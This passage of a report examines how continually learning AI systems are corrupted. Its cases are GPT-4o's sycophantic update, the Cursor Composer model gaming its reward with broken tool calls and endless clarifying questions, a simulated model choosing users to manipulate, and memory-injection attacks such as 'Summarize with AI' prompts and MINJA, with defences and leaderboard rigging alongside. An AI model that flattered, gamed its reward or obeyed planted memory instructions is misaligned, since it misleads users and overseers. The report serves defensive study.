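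OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem before release. The model did well on offline tests, which OpenAI runs before any customer sees a model, but these did not measure flattery. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new model and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of users who kept the old one. People liked the new model. But it had trained on ratings of the same kind, so the test was likely to reward the same fault. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

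| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The update reaches all users |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the model's standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | It begins restoring an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, later reported details that OpenAI had left out, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The April version, known internally as HH, had won the A/B test partly because people who used it were more likely to return the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations and praised users too much, and set up an internal messaging channel to discuss the problem.

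The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI's announcement described it as more balanced, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not restore an even earlier version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A rollback removes everything the newer model learned, useful or not, and it helps only if the developer has kept a version from before the fault appeared.

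#### How much the ratings contributed

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, staff similarly concluded that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. But OpenAI's fuller account describes several causes, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A system message contains standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. OpenAI reduced much of the harm on the Sunday by changing this message. That fits the designer's explanation, but training on user feedback may still have contributed, since a new instruction can also suppress a habit the model learned in training.

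Models can learn to flatter users without any ratings from the public. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured several families of open models at successive stages of training. On tests of social flattery, such as validating what users tell a model about themselves, flattery generally increased most when models learned to imitate example answers, before any preference tuning. On another test, models trained only on a large body of text already abandoned correct answers at high rates. These results are evidence against blaming ratings for flattery in general, but they do not explain why one version of GPT-4o flattered more than the previous one, since both had gone through all these stages. OpenAI could have isolated the effect of the ratings by repeating the training without them, but neither of its posts reports doing so.

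The update's harm is also hard to estimate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. But some of the troubling conversations began in March, before HH, and the chatbot may not have caused every crisis. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 people would include about seven such users, too few to affect the overall result even if the model harmed all of them.

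#### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's two posts promised changes that correspond fairly closely to the failures they admitted.

| Promised change | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Block a release over deception, unreliability or personality, even if users like the model | Good metrics outweighed the testers' doubts |
| Include flattery in the release check | No release test measured it |
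| Give hands-on testing more weight | Testers had noticed something the numbers missed |
| Let volunteers try some models before release | A/B tests mainly produced aggregate figures |
| Give long-term satisfaction more weight in training | Short-term approval had too much influence |
| Announce small updates and list their known limitations | OpenAI had not expected users to notice much change |
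| Offer several default personalities | One default could not suit 500 million weekly users |

Some results were visible by the end of 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI sped up its work on tests for flattery, and that GPT-5, released in August, validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Customers could also choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". The promise to block releases is harder to check, because outsiders learn of a blocked model only if the company discloses it or someone leaks it.

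Long-term satisfaction is also a less reliable safeguard than it sounds, because HH did well on return visits, which are one measure of it. The commercial reason to value return visits also remained. In October 2025, after some users complained that GPT-5 was cold, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with people. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

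### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Cursor updates its coding model far more often than OpenAI updated GPT-4o. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains Composer, a model that edits programs for its customers. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the updated model for losses in quality and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

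Because the cycle is short, nearly all the feedback concerns the version of the model that Cursor is about to train, so the training can correct that version's current mistakes. Feedback on an older version may concern mistakes the model no longer makes. The feedback is still noisy, so Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in customers' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues do not report how many people took part, how uncertain the figures are, or whether the percentages are relative changes. If 10% of users sent a dissatisfied message before the change, a relative fall of 3.13% would leave 9.7%, whereas a fall of 3.13 percentage points would leave 6.9%. In either case, this is a rare published measurement of gains from real customers'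 behaviour.

#### Two faults in the reward

Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. To read a file or run a command, it has to send a correctly formatted request, known as a tool call. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to send a broken call when it was likely to fail at the task.

Suppose the model would succeed at a hard task one time in five, and that it earns one point for success and loses one for failure. An attempt then averages −0.6 points. A broken call loses no points because it never reaches the training program. As training makes genuine attempts less likely, broken calls can become more likely, since the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 100%. Discarding bad examples is normal when training on curated data, but here it let the model avoid penalties by making broken calls. Cursor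 fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

The other fault was that Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged further ones, and the rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward.

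#### Exploits as bug reports

Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real users makes such exploits easier to find. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users have work to do and will object if the model does not help them. Each exploit therefore becomes, in effect, a bug report that Cursor can use to improve its training.

This argument holds when the fault interferes with the customer's work. A programmer who asks for an edit and gets a fourth question will notice. But the programmer may not notice code that runs correctly but skips a security check, like the code Hillel and colleagues trained a model to write. The edit stays and the programmer doesn't complain, so both of Cursor's published measures improve. The flaw may be discovered months and hundreds of updates later, when someone breaks in, and the feedback on the original edit will still be positive.

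Jackson and colleagues' argument depends on the reward truly capturing what users want. The booking simulations violated this condition because the users could not see the failure. It is also unclear how much Cursor's customers helped detect the exploits. The company noticed the drop in editing by watching a statistic, and its post does not explain how it discovered the broken calls. An exploit that affects neither customers' behaviour nor a statistic the company watches would not produce a bug report.

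Cursor expects clearer feedback as Composer takes on longer tasks, because customers will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should expose more faults, though not a hidden security flaw in a program that otherwise works. Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organizations. If a model were tuned for a company with 50 programmers, one person could supply about 2% of the feedback, far more than in a model that learns from all users. Any damage that person caused would stay within the company. The post does not discuss hostile users.

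### Planted memories

An attacker can also change what an assistant does for one person without affecting its weights. Microsoft (2026) reported on 10 February that businesses were planting recommendations in assistants' memories. A website's "Summarize with AI" button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled prompt that asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the business as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the business in conversations weeks later.

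Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were all real businesses rather than criminals, and they included health and financial services and one security firm. Some prompts inserted whole paragraphs of advertising into the memory. Free tools generate the buttons, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to get AI assistants to cite a website more often.

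These figures count attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether anyone's recommendations changed. It found that the attacks' success varied between assistants and over time, and that some attacks reported earlier no longer worked. The search covered only links in emails, so it could not measure how common the buttons are on the web. Microsoft also sells the security software it recommends for finding such links, although it published its search terms and examples of the prompts.

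Defences that screen for hostile accounts miss this attack because the victim's own account submits the prompt. The victim can delete the entry from the assistant's memory, but must first suspect it is there.

### MINJA and memories that users share

Some AI agents keep one memory for all their users. They store past requests with the reasoning used to answer them, and look up the most similar ones when a new request arrives. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed how an ordinary user could corrupt such a memory using only requests, in an attack called MINJA.

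Suppose an attacker wants a hospital's agent to confuse patient A with patient B. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a claim that A's data are now saved under B. The agent repeats this claim in its reasoning, looks up B, and stores the exchange. The attacker then sends similar questions with less and less of the added text. The agent keeps substituting B for A because it retrieves its earlier exchanges from memory and copies them. Eventually it stores a normal question about A together with reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent may retrieve this record and return B's prescription.

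| Agent | What the attacker swapped | False records stored | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records (MIMIC-III) | Patients | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Hospital records (eICU) | Medications | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Shopping, with GPT-4 | Products | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Shopping, with GPT-4o | Products | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | Answers about a chosen term | 100% | 68.9% |

The attacks on the question-answering agent had the same success rates with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Across all tests, the attackers managed to store 98.2% of the false records and misled the agent in 76.8% of later requests.

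Hostile requests were difficult to filter. When Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any request that might be risky, it caught 123 of 135 hostile requests about MIMIC-III patients but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. A more specific instruction worked well for the hospital agent but caught no hostile requests in the shopping or question-answering tests.

The main doubt about MINJA is whether it would work in a memory that already contains many genuine records. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the hospital attack with two smaller models. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama-3.1-8B. When it started with six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

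That large drop comes from a small experiment, which tested one pair of patients and only two hostile requests per attack. Its agent also chose records by comparing letters rather than meaning. Dong and colleagues had also raised the number of genuine requests from 25 to 100, which reduced the attack's success from 68.9% to 31.1% for MIMIC-III patients, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% for eICU medications and hardly at all for shopping. Genuine records seem to protect the agent when they closely resemble the victim's request and so displace the false ones, which would leave a patient nobody has asked about before with little protection.

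Another doubt is whether users share a memory in practice. Dong and colleagues give ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" switch as an example of such sharing, but it covers only training and does not place one customer's saved notes in another customer's conversations. MINJA is therefore more relevant to an agent that serves a whole hospital or company than to a personal chatbot. Other memory attacks rely on conditions that simple maintenance could remove. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that one of them, Zombie Agents, has to store the same hostile text hundreds of times, which would fail if the memory removed duplicates.

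### Recording where a memory came from

Memory filters usually check for hostile instructions, so they can miss false statements that contain none. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted plain falsehoods in a standard memory test, such as a short exchange in which a user with 20 Spotify playlists was told there were 15. The falsehoods made up only 1.2% of the stored material, but the agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. A filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in other tests rejected none of the 360 false memories, because it had no means of checking facts such as how many playlists the user had.

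Several researchers therefore propose recording each memory's source. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a system that stores four fields with every memory: which agent created it, through what kind of connection, how far the system trusted that agent at the time, and every later change. If an agent turns out to be hostile, the operator can find everything it wrote. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that trust based only on a memory's wording is easy to exploit, because a confident falsehood scores well. Its method scores the wording and the source separately and uses the lower score. If a persuasive note scores 0.9 for wording but the website it came from scores 0.2, the note gets 0.2.

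Accurate provenance labels can be very effective against attacks. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), attacks succeeded about 80% of the time when the agent ignored where memories came from, and never when it took their origin into account. Some attacks succeeded again when the attacker could forge the origin.

Karunanidhi found that the same idea can also exclude correct memories. The tested system, which Karunanidhi's own company develops, ranked memories by adding a score for their source to a score for how closely they matched the question. At the original setting, a trusted source could offset a similarity difference of 0.175. The false memories gained 0.32 by imitating the wording of the questions, so the defence had no detectable effect. Giving the source more weight restored much of the lost accuracy, but an untrusted memory then lost 0.245 points, more than half of the 0.45 it could earn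 from a perfect match. When the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the agent retrieved none of them, and its accuracy fell to about 4%.

Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many untrusted memories can appear in the agent's prompt, instead of lowering their scores, but has not built such a system. The limit would leave room for an outsider's correction while preventing outsiders from filling the whole prompt, though a false memory could still take one of the allowed places.

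The labels can also be wrong from the start. Karunanidhi's system treats a user's own messages as trusted, as many systems would. The "Summarize with AI" buttons place a company's text in the user's input box, so a system that labels everything in that box as the user's words would label the advertisement as trusted. To prevent this, the system would have to record that the text arrived through a link. Karunanidhi also cites Louck's proof that attackers can disguise the source of a text. For example, if an agent summarizes a hostile web page and saves the summary as its own work, the label no longer identifies the page as the source. Louck proposes labeling text with its original source when it first enters the system and preventing later processing from raising its trust level without independent confirmation.

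### What separate memories contain

Giving each user a separate memory blocks the basic form of MINJA, because the attacker's records never reach the doctor's account. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could still hijack the victim's account, but this would require breaking into a separate account for every victim. In a shared memory, one poisoned record can mislead everyone who asks about the same patient.

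Keeping each user's memory separate does not stop attacks that reach users through links, documents or web pages. In Microsoft's study, each visitor who clicked the button delivered the company's instruction to their own assistant, so the companies did not need access to anyone else's account. A popular website could affect thousands of users' memories this way.

What a system remembers about a user can also make honest feedback more dangerous. OpenAI found that memory worsened GPT-4o's flattery in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally. In the simulations with susceptible users, the model used private notes to decide which users to manipulate.

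The separation can also fail later. If a poisoned note in an assistant's memory leads it to recommend a company, and the user gives the answer a thumbs-up, the provider may train on that conversation. The advertisement could then influence the shared model, even though the note never left the user's account. To prevent this, the provider could avoid training on answers that relied on saved notes, or check where the notes came from first.

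Keeping memories separate also keeps useful corrections private. If the nurse corrects an outdated dose in her own assistant's memory, her colleagues still get the old one. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues explain that their hospital agent shares its memory because one employee's requests can help others. A hospital could keep new records private until a pharmacist approves them for general use, which would preserve some of that benefit but take up the pharmacist's time.

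### Hostile votes and missing evidence

None of these four cases establishes that hostile ratings changed a deployed language model. Tay's attackers supplied text, GPT-4o's raters were apparently sincere, Cursor's model learned on its own to exploit faults in its reward, and the planted memories did not change any weights.

There is better evidence of users poisoning other kinds of system. The *Case Studies Page* describes an attack on VirusTotal, a service where people share suspicious files and security companies collect examples of malware. Somebody used a program to generate many variants of one piece of ransomware and uploaded them within a short time. Several security products began to identify the variants as that ransomware, although most of the variants would not run. Researchers at McAfee noticed the unusual rise in reports and found that all the files had the same compilation time.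 Outsiders did corrupt shared training data in this case, but they supplied the examples rather than only voting on them.

*Exploring Possibility Space* reproduces a developer's comment about a smaller case, an experimental chatbot that began making racist remarks a day or two after its launch. The developer searched the logs and traced the behaviour to one abusive user. Months later the bot had improved but still relapsed occasionally. This is only an anecdote, but the developer had access to logs, which outsiders lacked for Tay.

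To confirm an attack through ratings, an investigator would need the ratings, some way to link the hostile accounts, and the model from before and after the update. Ideally, they would also retrain the model without the suspicious ratings to see whether the fault disappeared. Usually only the provider can do this. The provider has legitimate reasons not to publish everything, since the conversations are private and details of a successful attack could help other attackers. It also has a commercial reason to keep quiet about an attack that nobody else has noticed. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

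The failures that become public are a biased sample. Tay's abuse appeared on Twitter, and GPT-4o flattered people so extravagantly that they posted the results online. A false drug dose that appears only in answers to one unusual question would attract much less attention. In a post promoting its training method, Cursor described two exploits it had found and fixed. Meta's published analysis of the ratings from BlenderBot 3 is a useful exception, but it covers a research chatbot.

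Incident databases can help collect scattered cases, but they depend on the accuracy of earlier reports and may add errors. For example, OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor with an AI-written summary, states that over 50 companies were involved, but Microsoft had found 50 prompts from 31 companies.

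## Evidence on rate limits, slower updates and human review

A provider can limit the effect of an attack without proving that one occurred. It can restrict how much each account contributes, how much weight those contributions get in an update, and how fast the updated model reaches everyone. The provider doesn't need to tell honest users from hostile ones to apply these limits, but all of them can delay or discard honest corrections.

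### Contribution caps, weights and the price of an account

Suppose 10,000 accounts rate a chatbot's answers on one subject. A hundred are hostile and cast 200 votes each, while the honest ones cast two each. The table shows the hostile share of the vote total under different rules, and how that share changes if the attacker adds accounts until 4,000 are hostile.

| Rule | 100 hostile accounts | 4,000 hostile accounts |
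|---|---|---|
| No limit | 50% | 98% |
| At most five votes per account | 2.5% | 50% |
| Same total weight for every account | 1% | 29% |

A cap of five votes doesn't affect the honest users here, because none of them casts that many. But 500 hostile votes remain, five times as many as Hillel and colleagues used to plant a false headline in one experiment. With 4,000 accounts casting five votes each, the attacker is back to the original 20,000 votes. The protection from a cap therefore depends largely on how much a new account costs. Restoring the attack costs about $12,000 at $3 per account, but almost nothing if a free email address is enough to register.

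Giving every account the same total weight is stricter, but it gives a nurse who corrects 40 outdated doses no more influence than someone who clicked once. The Influence Limiter avoids this by letting an account's weight grow with its track record.

A slower release does not change these shares. If a provider gives an updated model to 1% of its ten million users for the first three days, a false dose can reach at most 100,000 people, and one of them may report it. If nobody does, the false dose reaches everyone on the fourth day. The other 99% of users also get genuine corrections three days late.

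### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Researchers' most careful measurements of what it takes to rig a ranking are of Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a site where visitors write prompts and vote on pairs of anonymous answers. The votes matter for training as well as publicity. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models there, to help them improve those models.

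An attacker first has to work out which model wrote which answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) did this by collecting answers to fixed prompts and training a simple classifier on the words each model used. With the best prompts, the classifier recognized most models more than 95% of the time. Starting from 1.7 million past votes, they then simulated an attacker who votes for or against one model whenever it appears and otherwise abstains.

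| Change in rank | Rigged votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, fourth to fifth | 163 | 10,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o, third to fourth | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The attacker has to send about 60 prompts for every vote, because the site picks models at random and seldom picks the one the attacker is targeting. A limit on prompts therefore hinders this attacker far more than the same limit on votes.

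Huang and colleagues express the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost}=\left\lceil\frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{detector}}$$

where *N* is the number of actions, *m* is the most that one account may take, and the three *c* terms are the prices of an account, an action and the classifier. Without any defences, one account is enough and the attacker pays little more than the $440 for the classifier.

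If accounts cost $3 each and each can send 100 prompts in total, taking Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first requires 2,060 accounts, which cost $6,180. If the limit is 100 prompts a day instead, an attacker willing to take a month needs only 69 accounts, which cost about $200. So a daily limit mostly slows the attacker down, while a lifetime limit makes the attack more expensive but eventually shuts out loyal users.

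Huang and colleagues consider logins the most effective way to raise the price of an account, though they warn that people may vote differently when they are no longer anonymous. Their figures come from simulations and the cost formula, so they do not measure how much logins reduced rigging on the live site. In January 2025 the site already had bot protection and rate limits, and was adding logins. Its operators knew of no attempt to rig the rankings. An older version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* describes the planned logins as optional, which would not stop an attacker who declined to log in.

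Another defence is to make each action more expensive. If the site ignored prompts it had seen before, the attacker would need a new prompt and a new classifier each time, at about $2.20 per prompt, or roughly $450,000 for 206,000 prompts. This would not stop a developer from promoting its own model, because the developer could train the model to leave a hidden mark in its answers.

#### Cheaper attacks

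*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* found a way for an attacker to use nearly every prompt to promote a chosen model. Chatbot Arena scores models so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. All the scores depend on one another, so a vote against a close rival helps the promoted model even when that model isn't in the comparison. With 20,000 rigged votes, this strategy raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on comparisons that included the promoted model. Adding up to 100,000 honest votes afterwards lowered the promoted models by only about one place.

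The study also tested a check for accounts whose votes differ from the usual pattern. When the attacker cast about 20% of the votes normally, the check caught only 20% of cases, and the attack kept more than 85% of its effect.

Some attacks need no dishonest votes. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, added up to 10,000 comparisons in a single language to a collection of about 100,000 votes. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place when the extra prompts were in Hungarian, which it handled well compared with its rivals. A filter for false votes would find nothing, since each vote reflected a real preference. The researchers suggest verifying logins, grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight.

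In the same study, moving a model by two or three places took under 2% of all votes, and the number needed grew roughly in proportion to the total. If that held for Arena's main ranking, which has more than 5 million votes, an attacker might need up to 100,000. Honest votes dilute this attack because they all affect the same ranking, unlike the clean text around Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents.

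Changes in rank can also make an attack look stronger than it is, because the leading models are often almost tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing two of the 57,477 votes in one Arena collection changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. The researchers searched for the two votes with the most effect, which an ordinary attacker could not have done in advance. New models are more exposed than established ones because they have fewer votes. Arena may list a model after 1,000 votes, while GPT-4o had over 77,000 in the simulation.

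### Community Notes and agreement across viewpoints

On X, contributors to Community Notes write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. New contributors must build up a good record of rating notes before they can write them. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so a large group of allies cannot get one published by numbers alone. Meta has adopted the same kind of algorithm.

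The algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n*, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful", as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the average rating and *i<sub>u</sub>* is how generous the rater is. The number *f<sub>u</sub>* describes the rater's viewpoint, usually political, which the algorithm infers from past ratings, and *f<sub>n</sub>* describes the note's slant. The remaining term, *i<sub>n</sub>*, is the support that neither generosity nor shared views can explain. X publishes a note if *i<sub>n</sub>* is above about 0.40. If a thousand accounts with similar views praise a note, the algorithm attributes most of their praise to *f<sub>u</sub>f<sub>n</sub>*.

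An attacker can get round this by creating accounts that appear to hold different viewpoints. In *Gaming Consensus*, researchers at Stanford and X (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes as a person with a chosen viewpoint would. The algorithm placed the accounts across a wide range, from −0.4 to 0.4. If such accounts then all praise the same note, opponents appear to agree on it.

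Fewer than ten such ratings could lift 27% of the notes below the threshold above it. The attack worked much less well on poor notes. It could lift 7% of those with below-median scores and none of those that raters had clearly rejected. (The study's headline figure for below-median notes is 10.7%, but that assumes accounts with more extreme views than the simulated ones achieved.)

In rare cases, a hostile user can raise a note's score by rating it "not helpful". The algorithm in effect fits a line to the note's ratings, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis, and uses the line's height at the centre as the score. Suppose everyone who has rated a note has a viewpoint near −0.5 and likes it. If an account at −1 then rates it "not helpful", the line tilts upwards towards the centre, and the note's score rises.

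Selvam and colleagues estimate that promoting one note costs $30.50. This covers ten accounts with verified phone numbers, at $3 each for a month, and ten ratings, at about five cents each in labour. Nearly all of the cost is for the phone numbers, so the defence again depends mainly on the price of an identity.

X has since added a defence against attackers who choose which note to target. Contributors can still rate any note, but X also calculates a score from only the ratings it requested. If this score differs too much from the full one, X does not display the note as helpful. If X asks 1% of accounts about a given note, an attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts to have ten in the sample, which would cost around $3,000. This figure comes from the cost model, not from a test against real attackers. A chatbot provider could use a similar defence by asking randomly chosen users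 to rate particular answers and comparing their ratings with unsolicited ones.

The study tested the core algorithm without X's other safeguards. X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four favourable ratings from each side. The first two safeguards make it riskier to reuse accounts, so an attacker with many targets would pay more than the model's estimate. The four-rating requirement adds little protection because the attacker already has accounts on both sides.

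#### Suppressing good notes

Hostile raters can also suppress accurate notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran X's published code on 20,000 simulated notes and 10,750 simulated raters, some of whom marked down notes they thought good enough to publish. The code removes raters whose judgments too often differ from the final verdict, and this worked well while fewer than 10% of raters were hostile. When about 12% were hostile and always marked down such notes, they changed the final verdicts, so the filter no longer detected them and no helpful note was published. Each setting was run only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain. Coordinated groups making up 5–20% of raters could suppress the notes they targeted.

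An account's record is therefore only as reliable as the verdicts it is measured against, a weakness that the SafetyMix filters shared.

Requiring broad agreement also blocks helpful notes when nobody is hostile. In the simulation, the algorithm left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished when raters were honest but only some of them rated each note, as on X. When every rater rated every note, the figure was 1.3%. Truong and colleagues also cite figures from the real service, where only 8.3% of notes reached helpful status, after an average delay of 26 hours. By then, a post has usually reached most of the people who will ever see it.

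### Checking edits before publication on Wikipedia

Several language editions of Wikipedia hold back edits by new or anonymous users until a trusted volunteer approves them. Until then, readers see the last approved version of the page. Editors earn exemption through their editing record. For example, the German edition grants it automatically after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with a comment.

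*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) compared the 12 months before 17 editions introduced this system with the 12 months after. It counted an edit as bad if another editor later reversed it. The table gives the immediate changes, measured in standard deviations, which show how much each edition's monthly figures normally vary.

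| Editors | Bad edits that readers could see | All bad edits | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an account | −1.78 | −0.54 | −0.63 |
| With a new account | −1.76 | 0.02 | About 0 |
| Everyone | −1.27 | −0.40 | −0.32 |

The system clearly kept bad edits out of public view. The proportion of edits that others reversed hardly changed in any group, so the system did not lead people to contribute better edits. People without accounts contributed less. Tran and colleagues say this drop was not significant after correcting for multiple tests, but their reported p-value of 0.003 is below their threshold of 0.00625. The system also made newcomers slightly less likely to return. Among registered newcomers whose first edit was not published, 67% returned before the change, and that rate fell by about 2% afterwards.

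These results suggest that review before publication drives away fewer people than its critics feared. But the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so a moderate loss of participation across the whole community remains possible. It also counted only damage that somebody noticed, so a plausible but false drug dose that a reviewer approved and nobody reversed would count as a good edit.

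The length of the delay the system causes depends on the number of volunteers. At the time of the study, the German edition had 19,994 reviewers, and the median wait for an edit by someone without an account was two hours. The Russian edition had 2,422 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days. The Wikimedia Foundation stopped new installations in 2017, partly because they took staff time.

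Full review would be harder for a chatbot provider than for Wikipedia. A Wikipedia reviewer can compare a change to one article with the old text and its sources. A thumbs-up on a private conversation comes with no source, and a single rating may look harmless even though a thousand like it would change the model.

### How much a sampled review finds

A provider with millions of ratings can have people read only a small sample. Suppose that 250 of a million items are hostile, the number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed, and that staff review 1% of the items. They read 10,000 items, of which on average 2.5 are hostile. If a reviewer recognizes one hostile item in five, the chance of catching any at all is

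$$1-(1-0.01\times0.2)^{250}\approx 39\%$$

To raise this to 95%, the staff would have to read about 60,000 items, which at a minute each would take 1,000 hours for every update.

This calculation assumes that each hostile item has an independent chance of being caught. If all 250 promote the same falsehood, a reviewer who doesn't know that the claim is false will probably miss every one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the reviewer knows the subject and recognizes every hostile item they read. Reviewing a 1% sample would then catch at least one hostile item only about 18% of the time, and reading all million items would raise this only to 20%. For an attack on a specialist subject, hiring a reviewer who knows the subject would help more than reading more items.

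Catching one hostile item also does little by itself, since 249 others remain. It mainly helps staff search for similar items and for other ratings from the same account. If the attacker used a different account and different wording each time, that search may find nothing. False alarms add to the work. A reviewer who wrongly suspects 1% of honest items will flag about 100 of the 10,000, along with half a hostile item on average.

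Random samples give a fair estimate of how common poor feedback is, but they are a bad way to find something rare. Staff can improve their chances of finding it by also reading the items that would change the model most, or those on subjects where a mistake is dangerous.

### Reviewing the updated model

A reviewer who tests the updated model may detect an attack that nobody could find in the training data. The 250 hostile items make up only 0.025% of the million, but if they succeed, their effect appears when someone asks the right question. If the updated model gives the outdated dose in 60% of its answers to that question, a nurse who asks it three times has a 94% chance of seeing the error at least once.

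Testing the model's behaviour can also reveal faults that no hostile user caused. For example, a tester can deliberately make a booking tool fail to see whether the model reports the failure.

Choosing the questions for human review is difficult. One method is to give the old and new models the same large sample of users' questions and have people read only the answers that differ in substance. If 500 of 20,000 answers have changed, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each needs about 17 hours. The sample should include questions that mention a possible falsehood as well as open ones, since most of the falsehoods that Hillel and colleagues planted appeared only when the question mentioned them. Even a good sample would miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody types, and might miss behaviour that the model shows only to a few susceptible users.

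The more often a developer releases updates, the less time people have for this reading. Cursor tests and releases a new model about every five hours, so 17 hours of reading would take at least four people working the whole cycle, which would leave no time for training. A monthly release leaves plenty of time, but users live with known mistakes for longer. A developer could also release small updates quickly to a few users and have people review the accumulated changes before everyone gets them.

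Reviewers also need the authority to stop a release. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update, and the company released it anyway.

### Legal rules on systems that keep learning

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Developers must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. A separate paragraph of the article covers attacks on training data. The Act also requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after sale, which, according to one of its recitals, should help them deal sooner with the risks of systems that go on learning.

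The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act to postpone them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software for selecting job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot usually falls into neither group, so Article 15(4) would affect it mainly if a company built it into such a system.

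Article 15(4) sets a goal and leaves the method to the developer. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead lets medical device makers get certain future changes approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the device. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), a plan should contain the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects.

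The FDA reissued its guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a maker with such a plan need not submit a new application for each change the plan covers, though other changes may still require one. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes.

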